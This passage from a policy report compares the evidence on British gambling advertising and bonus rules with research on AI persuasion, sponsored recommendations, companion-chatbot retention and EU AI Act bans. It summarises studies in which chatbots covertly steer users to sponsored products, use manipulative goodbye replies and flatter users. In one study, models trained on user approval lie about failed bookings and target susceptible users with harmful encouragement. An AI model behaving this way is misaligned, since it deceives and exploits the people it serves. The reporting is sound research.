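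| Times the bonus must be staked | Average time playing | Average final balance | Players who met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 min 52 s | £2.87 | 76% |
| 5 | 3 min 27 s | £2.18 | 18% |
| 10 (now the legal maximum) | 3 min 35 s | £2.02 | 5% |
| 30 | 3 min 30 s | £1.77 | 0.2% |

Only the lowest wagering requirement shortened play. People offered a ten-times requirement played as long as those offered thirty times and regretted their decision about as much. A lower cap shortens play only for customers who complete the requirement, and almost nobody did at ten or thirty times. The offer was worth far more at one times than at thirty, but about as many people chose to play at every level, probably because 62% of participants had not noticed that there was a requirement.

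The Behavioural Insights Team recommended capping wagering requirements at one times the bonus. The Gambling Commission chose ten, partly because it accepted that operators sometimes need a low requirement to stop customers from withdrawing the bonus without betting it. The trial is the closest thing to a direct test of the cap. At ten times, more people could work out how much they would have to stake than at thirty, and more players met the requirement, though still only one in twenty. Playing time, regret and final balances did not detectably improve. These results do not prove that the cap is worthless, because the game lasted only a few minutes and had no deadline, and the researchers did not test the old 60-times terms.

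Customers also misunderstand offers that comply with the new rules. Torrance and his colleagues showed 585 gamblers a welcome bonus of 150% of the first deposit, which required customers to stake ten times the bonus (Torrance 2026, *Gamblers don’t understand ‘free bets’*). Someone who deposits £50 gets a £75 bonus and must stake £750, but the median guess was £500, which is ten times the deposit rather than the bonus. More than 90% guessed too low, and people at low risk of gambling harm did about as badly as those at high risk.

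Half the participants also saw a three-sentence worked example, and they found the offer significantly less attractive. Regulators could easily require such an example in addition to the cap. However, the experiment measured how people rated the offer but not whether they took it.

### Warnings

From 2014 to 2021, the main warning on British gambling ads was "When the fun stops, stop". The slogan came from the Senet Group, an industry body. According to *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, a 2021 analysis of the campaign, the group sometimes explained the slogan as advice to pause and sometimes as advice to give up for the day.

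Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the “when the fun stops, stop” gambling message*, tested the slogan in randomised online experiments. Participants could keep or gamble a £3 bonus they had earned. One experiment used online roulette with 1,500 people and another used football bets with 1,000. Across three experiments, the slogan did not reduce gambling, and the strongest effect in each was towards more gambling.

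Better-worded safety messages help a little, at least when measured by questionnaire. Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025), in *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*, showed 4,532 adults a mock gambling site with or without a safety message. Messages that presented safety tools as normal for everyone raised the share who intended to take some protective step from 21.1% to 24.5%, but did not do significantly better than a message an operator already used. The stakes were hypothetical and the site had no promotions competing with the message. The researchers treat the result as an upper limit on the effect in practice.

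An effect found in the laboratory can disappear in real life. *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis report* (Collerton, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 research projects. In a simulated game with more than 5,400 participants, monthly statements of past gambling reduced the average amount bet per round from £3.00 to as little as £2.79. When the team sent carefully designed messages to customers through a major bank's app, people engaged with the messages but did not change their behaviour.

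Changing how a choice is designed has worked better than adding text to it. In an earlier trial with the bookmaker bet365, also run by the Behavioural Insights Team, removing high suggested figures from the deposit-limit screen cut the limits that customers chose by about 45%. The trial involved real customers and the bookmaker only had to change a screen, but lower limits do not necessarily mean smaller losses.

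### The argument about cause

In June 2026 the House of Lords Liaison Committee heard from the gambling industry and its critics. Grainne Hurst, chief executive of the Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, said there was little evidence that advertising causes gambling harm (*Social and economic impact of the gambling industry*, 2026). She quoted the government's 2023 White Paper, which found a link between advertising and taking part in gambling but "little evidence of a causal link with gambling harms". CAP had also agreed with the industry on causation in 2018.

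Vaughan Lewis, a former gambling executive who advises the council, argued that operators advertise mainly to take customers from one another. He pointed out that spending on licensed gambling had fallen 7% in real terms over a decade, and 15% per adult. Dan Waugh, a consultant, added that weekly gambling by children had dropped by about two-thirds while betting firms were buying more space on football shirts.

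These trends are weaker evidence than they seem. Spending can fall for many reasons, and it might have fallen further with less advertising. Lewis also listed winning back former customers among the purposes of advertising. Some of those customers will have moved to a rival, but others will have stopped gambling, and bringing them back creates new demand. Waugh accepted that ads can be a problem for people who are trying to cut down, which concedes most of the critics' case about vulnerable people.

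Raffaello Rossi, a marketing researcher at the University of Bristol, told the Liaison Committee that he and 31 other researchers had objected to the government's demand for causal proof of harm. He argued that nobody can isolate the effect of a single gambling ad because people see them all day on phones, television, billboards and shirts. He noted that ministers had restricted advertising for unhealthy food in January without asking for such proof. James Grimes, a campaigner who has had a gambling addiction, thought the committee should ask whether advertising makes people gamble, because more gambling leads to more harm.

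Rossi went too far in saying that researchers cannot collect causal evidence, because the Australian team had randomly assigned people to opt out of direct marketing and measured harm afterwards. His point holds better for shirt sponsorship and billboards, since researchers cannot randomly assign who sees them. Grimes's argument holds only if at least some of the additional bets come from people they will hurt. That seems likely, given the studies that found stronger effects on higher-risk gamblers, but most of those studies relied on self-reports.

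The industry's position has held up less well. The White Paper's summary was reasonable in 2023, but by the time Hurst quoted it, the Australian trial had been out for three months, and Grimes had cited the trial that morning. The trial is flawed, but it is evidence of a causal link between advertising and harm, and the World Cup study is hard to reconcile with the claim that advertising only moves bettors between brands.

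### Bans in Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands

National bans have so far settled little about whether the rules reduce harm, though they should provide the best evidence because they change what a whole population sees. Italy's ban took effect in 2019, and the next year lockdowns closed its betting shops and stopped most sport. The Netherlands opened its online market to licensed operators in October 2021, then banned much of their advertising in July 2023, when many of them were still gaining customers. Belgium's near-ban also began in July 2023, so only a few years of figures are available.

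Official spending figures also cover only licensed operators. If T is everything people spend on gambling and c is the share that goes to licensed sites, the recorded figure is

R = c × T.

Suppose a country spends 100 on gambling and 70% of it goes to licensed sites, so recorded spending is 70. If an advertising ban cuts total spending to 90 while newly licensed sites raise the licensed share to 85%, recorded spending rises to 76.5 and the ban looks like a failure. If total spending instead stays at 100 and the licensed share falls to 60%, recorded spending drops to 60, and a ban that only drove people to illegal sites looks like a success. Telling these cases apart requires a good estimate of the licensed share, and nobody has a reliable one.

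The June hearing supplied some evidence about exposure. Lewis said that three clubs in Serie A, Italy's top football league, still have gambling sponsors despite the ban. He also said that the casino brand Stake gets round such bans by displaying the name of Kick, its partner streaming site. Grimes reported that the Dutch government had proposed a full ban that week because its existing limits had not done enough to protect young people from gambling ads.

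British voluntary limits have had similar trouble. Hurst credited the whistle-to-whistle ban with a 97% fall in the number of gambling ads children see in the periods it covers. But the ban applies only to commercials, and Rossi's team counted 13,000 gambling messages on shirts, hoardings and elsewhere during the same periods. Rossi's counts for the Premier League's opening weekend rose from 11,000 messages in 2023 to 29,000 in 2024, after football adopted a sponsorship code meant to limit gambling messages. The 2025 count was 27,000. Operators that lose one outlet can buy another, so a partial ban may not reduce exposure by much.

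Rockloff and colleagues say the ideal study would compare a country that restricts direct marketing with similar countries that do not. The same design would work for studying an advertising ban. The study would also have to measure harm directly, because spending figures would be misleading.

### Do limits send people to illegal sites?

Lewis called the choice "a straight trade-off", in which tighter restrictions push more customers to unlicensed sites that offer no self-exclusion and no checks on age or markers of harm. Hurst said customers would stake £17 billion on illegal sites in 2026 and twice that within two years. She also cited an estimate that illegal operators account for £800 million to £900 million of the roughly £2 billion spent each year on UK gambling advertising.

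The £17 billion can't be compared directly with the £18 billion that Lewis gave for all licensed gambling. The £17 billion is money staked, which counts the same pound again each time a customer wins it back and bets it, while the £18 billion appears to be what customers lose. If illegal sites keep about 5% of stakes, their customers lose about £850 million, which is close to 5% of the licensed total. Will Prochaska, who leads the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, put the illegal share at about 4% of the whole market and 9% of the online part. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the present size of the illegal market than it appears from their headline numbers.

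Prochaska and Lewis disagree about why people use unlicensed sites. Prochaska cited research by Virve Marionneau and Heather Wardle, who found that more than half of the people using unlicensed casinos in Britain were trying to get round their self-exclusion. Licensed sites must refuse these customers, so advertising by licensed sites could not keep them in the legal market. Lewis's own example was also about checks. An illegal site had emailed him that morning, boasting that it asked for no documents.

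Lord Foster asked Hurst whether limits on advertising would make the illegal market grow. She answered that it was already growing because of tax and regulation, "though not necessarily advertising restrictions". Her answer was a significant concession because the industry had been using the illegal market as an argument against advertising limits.

A ban on advertising could still help illegal sites by making licensed brands harder to recognise. Rossi replied that licensed operators already trade under about 2,000 names, so customers cannot tell which ones are legal. After a full ban, people could assume that any gambling ad was illegal. That would work only if they knew about the ban and illegal operators could not disguise their ads. Kick is an example of how they might do so.

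Even some displacement would not make a limit harmful overall. Suppose a limit removes £100 of losses from licensed sites, a fraction d of that reappears on illegal ones, and each pound lost there does m times as much harm. The limit still reduces harm as long as

d × m < 1.

If a fifth of the money moves to illegal gambling, that gambling would have to be five times as harmful per pound to cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured the share that moves or the relative harm for an advertising limit. The Lords committee was not convinced that displacement would be a serious problem, and the evidence it heard supports that view for advertising. The concern is more reasonable for bonus limits and identity checks, because illegal sites can offer bonuses or skip the checks, and customers notice the difference.

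### Which tools have the best evidence?

The table ranks the tools by how strong the evidence is that they reduce harm.

| Tool | Best evidence in its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on direct marketing | Australian bettors who opted out bet less, spent less and reported fewer harms | Most people asked to opt out dropped out of the analysis |
| Limits on inducements | Diaries link offers to more betting; the lowest wagering requirement shortened play | In the one trial, a cap of ten did no better than thirty on playing time or regret |
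| Advertising bans | Men bet more around matches on the channel that showed gambling ads | No clear result on harm from any national ban |
| Warnings | Small gains in simulated games and stated intentions | The main British slogan did not reduce gambling |

The evidence for limits on inducements is about as strong as the evidence for advertising bans. The study of television ads is better designed than the diary research on inducements, but a ban on all advertising goes much further than that study can support. Inducement limits also get some indirect support from the Australian trial, because the messages that participants stopped receiving often contained offers. Warnings have the weakest support, even though researchers have tested them more often than any other measure discussed here.

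This ranking applies to types of tool, not to Britain's versions of them. The Gambling Commission is evaluating the 62 measures in the White Paper, including the opt-in rule for direct marketing that took effect in May 2025. Hurst told the Lords in June that she expected results within months, possibly by the end of the year.

No published study has evaluated the January 2026 bonus rules. They will be hard to evaluate because the cap and the ban on mixed-product promotions applied to every operator on the same day, which leaves no comparison group. New rules on deposit limits followed in June, the month the World Cup began, so a change in betting over the year could have several causes. The Commission could have avoided some of these problems by starting with a randomly chosen half of operators, or by requiring all operators to hand over account data from before and after the change. Collerton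 and colleagues recommend a central database that operators would have to contribute to. Without one, operators will keep the best evidence about who is harmed.

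## What do studies show about AI that persuades, upsells or fosters compulsive use?

In experiments, chatbots have changed people's opinions in a few minutes, steered them to sponsored products without most of them noticing, and kept them talking after they said goodbye. There is much less evidence that these effects build up over weeks or harm anyone. Most of the experiments were short and paid people to take part, weaknesses they share with the laboratory research on gambling bonuses and warnings.

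### Persuasion in a single conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models, which was instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

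The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinions by almost 12 points. Talking was more persuasive than reading. In one comparison, GPT-4o moved people by about nine points in conversation and by 6.1 points with a 200-word text. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, and then train it further to behave in particular ways, a stage called post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much each stage, and other changes, added to a model's persuasive effect:

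| Change | Extra points of opinion change |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times more computing power in the first stage of training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Generating at least 12 replies each time and sending the one that a second model predicts will persuade best (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |

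The models persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values and other political campaigning techniques were less persuasive than facts.

Overall, the researchers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive setting combined would move opinions by 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about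 one.

The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product, not the reason the arguments work. One model that was told to make things up made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A ban on misleading claims would therefore protect people from false information but probably leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

Some research has suggested that access to personal data makes AI more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, education and similar information. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human who lacked it. GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two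 differed.

The study became well known as evidence that AI can exploit personal data. In September 2026, an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error. After the correction, GPT-4 with personal details did not do significantly better than GPT-4 without them, so its advantage over humans may have come from its general ability. The estimated gain from the details was still large (49% higher odds) but very uncertain. Together with the small effect in the far bigger study, this result suggests that a few demographic facts add little. Neither study tested a model with months of someone's own conversation, which a companion chatbot has.

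Gambling regulators care more about what people do than what they believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults to test whether a model could get people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the model's attempts to persuade raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also led people to give 8p more of a small bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

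The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Telling the model to use information worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Gambling offers work similarly, since a free bet does not need to convince a regular bettor that betting is a good idea. However, signing a petition costs almost nothing, and participants were paid to sit through the conversation.

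### Eight weeks of ordinary use

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes may rarely have the kind of conversation these experiments created. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform to find out. They recruited registered voters in three American states, let them get used to the assistant for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks.

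In one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

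The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the subject. After five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to every group's home page, but 40% of the hidden-persuasion group still never saw a mention. If the hidden arguments affected only the other 60%, the effect on them was about

0.034 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.057,

still only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Scarce openings are therefore only part of the explanation. An argument slipped into a reply about something else also seems to persuade much less than a conversation devoted to it.

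Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That is reasonable for politics, which most people seldom discuss with an assistant, but less reassuring for shopping or companionship. A shopping assistant has a chance to persuade people whenever they ask what to buy, and a companion app has one whenever a user tries to leave. In another part of the same project, the researchers directed people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and part of the change remained three weeks later.

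### Sponsored recommendations

According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks the ads were reportedly earning revenue at an annual rate of about $100 million.

Ads beside a chatbot's answer work much like ads beside search results, but a model that argues for the sponsor is different. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared the two by asking 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, a random fifth of which they had secretly marked as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models. The researchers then asked whether the system had favoured any books, and which. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed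 nothing.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

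People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people. Only 22.3% of people in the openly persuasive version noticed any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

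The label reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of about ten points, so a label may still help a little. The comparison is also slightly weaker because they tested the label two weeks after the first experiment, on different people. More than half the people who received a clear warning still chose a book the chatbot was promoting.

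The models praised the sponsored books, but the techniques most closely linked to success were attaching caveats to the other books or describing them briefly and flatly. The models rarely invented claims. A recommendation could be biased without containing a false statement, because the bias was in how fully and favorably the model described each book. The ASA's practice of judging an ad's overall impression would suit this kind of persuasion better than a rule against false statements.

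The study does not show that the chatbot made people buy more. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. The chatbot changed which book people picked but not how much they wanted a book, much as the gambling industry says advertising moves bettors between brands without creating new demand. But participants had to choose a book, and the researchers paid for it, whereas someone deciding whether to upgrade an AI companion subscription can decline and would be spending their own money.

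Evidence on that kind of upselling is still mostly anecdotal. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, cites a woman whose husband had made $10,000 in purchases in a virtual-girlfriend app. Figueroa, a legal scholar, argues that hidden advertising in companion chats should be illegal because users reasonably think they are in a relationship, not a sales conversation.

Users have some ways to defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* tested twelve models whose instructions favoured sponsored products, and reports that a short request for a table defeated the steering. This is an easy remedy for someone who suspects a problem, but most people in the book experiment suspected nothing. Relying on each user to act has the same weakness as asking bettors to unsubscribe from every operator by hand.

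### Agents that buy for the user

Some AI systems can now make purchases themselves. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, December 2026). The agents can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects.

In the book experiment, people still saw several titles and picked one. An agent can compare and choose products for the user, so it could leave a rival product out instead of describing it blandly. A "Sponsored" label would not protect the user if only the agent saw it. The user might learn of the purchase from a receipt and would have no easy way to see the alternatives.

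An agent could also protect its user. It does not get tired or feel cravings, so someone who tends to overspend could tell it in the morning to refuse certain purchases at night, much as gamblers can exclude themselves from betting. Whether agents help or harm will depend largely on whose instructions they follow when the user's interests conflict with the provider's. The book experiment does not show which is more likely, because it left the final choice to a person.

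### Replies to goodbyes

De Freitas and colleagues provide the clearest experimental evidence on keeping people in a chat. Their audit found manipulative replies to goodbyes in five popular companion apps, and they also tested the effects of such replies. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's reply and told participants they could leave or continue for as long as they wanted.

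People who received a polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. All five manipulative replies kept people longer, and enjoyment explained none of the extra use. People who received the most effective reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of that effect. Replies that tried to restrain the user, such as one in which the character grabbed the person's arm, provoked short, angry answers.

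The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept talking. People repeated that they wanted to leave in about three-quarters of these conversations and answered politely in 43%. One person reassured a chatbot that claimed to fear being alone. A second experiment found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect did not depend on a long relationship.

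This falls short of showing compulsive use. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so some may have been in no hurry to leave. The extra time was only about 80 seconds, in a single paid session. But a regulator would look for this pattern of people continuing to use a product while saying they want to stop, and an app can repeat the tactic at the end of every session.

Complaints would be a poor way to find the worst cases. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people, the clinging and coercive ones made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply did not, although it had kept people in the conversation longest. A company could use the most effective tactic with little damage to its reputation. The ASA addresses a similar problem by monitoring gambling ads without waiting for complaints.

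### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to different kinds of conversation. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

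In a month-long trial of ChatGPT, participants who spent more time with it each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and someone having a bad month might well talk more, so the result does not show that the extra time caused the loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made the average participant better or worse off.

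In the randomized part of the trial, people with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so a more expressive design increased use by about 40%. At the same level of use, the voice groups were a little less lonely and dependent than the text group, though this advantage faded among heavy users. That comparison is hard to interpret because the voice changed how long people talked. Most participants also started with little emotional dependence on chatbots. The average was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot.

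*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. The researchers corrected statistically for those who dropped out, but such corrections rely on assumptions about why people leave. Users were also not randomly assigned to use the app for companionship, so other differences between them could explain the result.

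*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a small randomised trial that points the other way. Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is a reason not to assume that a product is addictive because it talks like a friend, although 21 days is short and 183 people are too few to show what happens to a vulnerable minority.

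Researchers can avoid part of the problem by randomising how the chatbot behaves instead of how long people use it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek or avoid a relationship with users, and tested different strengths over 20 daily sessions. The effects depended on both the strength of the setting and the length of exposure, so an average over all users and settings could miss them.

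Averages can also hide what happens to a minority of users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to analyse more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional involvement. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. Gambling harm is also concentrated in a minority, but emotional involvement is not harm, and the study does not show how many of those users were worse off for it.

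### How training on approval can single out susceptible users

A chatbot can learn to exploit vulnerable people even if nobody at the company wants it to. Providers can train models on user feedback, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, which makes well-rated replies more common. But people may approve of replies that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed a conflict with a flattering model trusted it more, said they were more likely to use it again, and were less willing to repair the conflict than those who talked to a franker model.

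Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on user approval. They started with a small model that already had safety training and used other AI models to play the users. In each round, they collected the simulated users' ratings and trained the model on them.

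Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed. Admitting the failure brought poor ratings, so the trained model told users that the booking had succeeded. In another, it encouraged simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rated encouragement highly.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The trained model encouraged those users and gave the other 98% sensible advice. Some simple algebra shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose a share q of users give a harmful reply extra approval g, and everyone else marks it down by l. If the model gave everyone the same reply, the harmful one would raise total approval only if

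qg > (1 − q)l.

If 2% of users are susceptible to a harmful reply, giving it to everyone raises average approval only if the gain from each susceptible user is more than 49 times the loss from each other user. But if the conversation reveals who is susceptible, the model can give the harmful reply to those users alone, which raises average approval however small the group is. Training for approval therefore pushes models towards treating people differently whenever their words reveal how they will react.

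Gambling operators face a related temptation, because the data that shows a customer is in trouble also shows that the customer is likely to respond to a bonus. At a bookmaker, someone usually designs the offer or chooses the mailing list, whereas with AI the selection happens in training and may not be recorded in any document.

The usual safeguards did not work well. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began to discourage users from travelling, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

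The main limitation is that a model played the users. Its background notes made the susceptible ones sound gullible, although the researchers got similar results when they didn't tell the model that these users were gullible. They tested models of up to 27 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often commercial chatbots do it. Williams and colleagues point out that companies already retrain on feedback from deployed systems, so a provider could check for targeting by comparing its model's replies to susceptible users with its replies to others.

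### The Character.AI case

A lawsuit may establish little about whether a chatbot caused harm. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her teenage son died by suicide. She said that one of its chatbots had had intense exchanges with him and encouraged him to harm himself. Figueroa notes that the parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, before any final ruling. No court therefore decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. In the Ashton case, by contrast, a British judge heard the evidence and ruled on what Betfair had owed its customer.

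The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had once been worth more than $1 billion and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026).

Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats in the bankruptcy, TechSpot (November 2026) reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI (December 2026) said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

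Such chats may reveal a person's fears in their own words. A new owner could use them to recognise users in distress or to keep those users paying.

### How the evidence compares with gambling

The AI experiments are often better designed than the gambling research, but they measure less important outcomes. In the largest persuasion study, fewer than 4% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group. The Australian trial of opting out of gambling messages lost a far larger share, but its participants were betting their own money in daily life, and the researchers asked about harm.

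| | AI | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on behaviour in a controlled test | Strong: large randomised experiments on petitions, book choices and goodbyes | Moderate: short online games with small stakes |
| Effect in everyday life | One eight-week trial, on political opinions, with almost no effect | More bets around matches with TV gambling ads; lower spending after opting out of messages |
| Harm | Heavy use goes with loneliness and dependence, but the cause is unclear | Fewer reported harms after opting out, in a trial with heavy dropout |
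| How many people are affected | No reliable estimate | A standard questionnaire gives 4% of British adults who had gambled in the past year |
| Effect of a protective rule | A label and warning made little difference in one experiment | The main slogan did not reduce gambling; a bonus cap of ten did no better than thirty on playing time |

The evidence that chatbots can steer choices is at least as good as the evidence that gambling ads do. The evidence that chatbots cause lasting harm is weaker and comes mainly from surveys, individual tragedies and a training experiment with simulated users. This is partly because researchers have studied gambling for decades and companion chatbots for only a few years.

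Access to data is a problem in both gambling and AI research. Researchers can build a chatbot far more easily than they can set up a bookmaker, and Velez and De Freitas ran their experiments on chatbots they built. But the people who use a researcher's chatbot are mostly paid volunteers. Providers hold the records of the heaviest users, and the study of 3 million ChatGPT conversations was possible because OpenAI staff took part.

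## Which similar rules already apply to AI?

Several laws already limit how AI systems may influence people, but none is as detailed as the British rules on gambling offers. The European Union bans manipulative AI only where significant harm is likely, so the ban does not cover most ordinary upselling. Some American states and China have adopted rules for companion chatbots. The rules most similar to the gambling rules, which would cover compulsive features and paid recommendations, are still EU proposals.

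### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act prohibits a short list of AI practices outright, and two of them concern influence over people. Article 5(1)(a), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and subliminal ones, meaning techniques that work below a person's awareness. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German network regulator, splits the ban into four conditions that must all hold:

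- someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

The third condition is demanding because the technique must both appreciably weaken someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

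Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Paul Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* explains that this ban also requires that the AI distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The nearest gambling rule is 16.3.2 of the CAP Code, on exploiting the susceptibilities of vulnerable people, but CAP's idea of vulnerability is wider and includes anyone at risk of gambling more than they want to. Under the AI Act, a severe addiction might count as a disability, but it is hard to see which category would cover a lonely or recently bereaved person.

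Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and apply to providers of AI systems and the businesses that use them. Inhumain's *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Flutter in 2021, 7% would have been about £420 million, roughly 360 times what its subsidiary paid for the Sky Vegas emails. But regulators may fine companies much less than the maximum, and the Gambling Commission could also have set a far larger penalty in the Sky Vegas case.

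A provider can break the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation without meaning to manipulate anyone, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The provision's phrase "the objective, or the effect" supports this reading. This matters because Williams and colleagues found that training a model on user approval can teach it to target susceptible people without any instruction to do so. But the provision also uses the word "purposefully", so a provider could still argue that behavior its model picked up in training was not "purposefully" manipulative.

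### An upselling chatbot under Article 5

Suppose a chatbot's hidden instructions tell it to praise a premium subscription and to describe the basic one briefly and flatly. A user who would have been happy with the basic plan chooses the premium plan and pays an extra €10 a month for a year, €120 in total.

The first condition is clearly met. The second depends on how the chatbot steers users. Openly recommending the company's own product is ordinary selling, but hiding an instruction to play down the cheaper plan could be deceptive. On the third condition, the experiment with sponsored e-books suggests that this kind of steering can change the choices of about a third of people, usually without their noticing.

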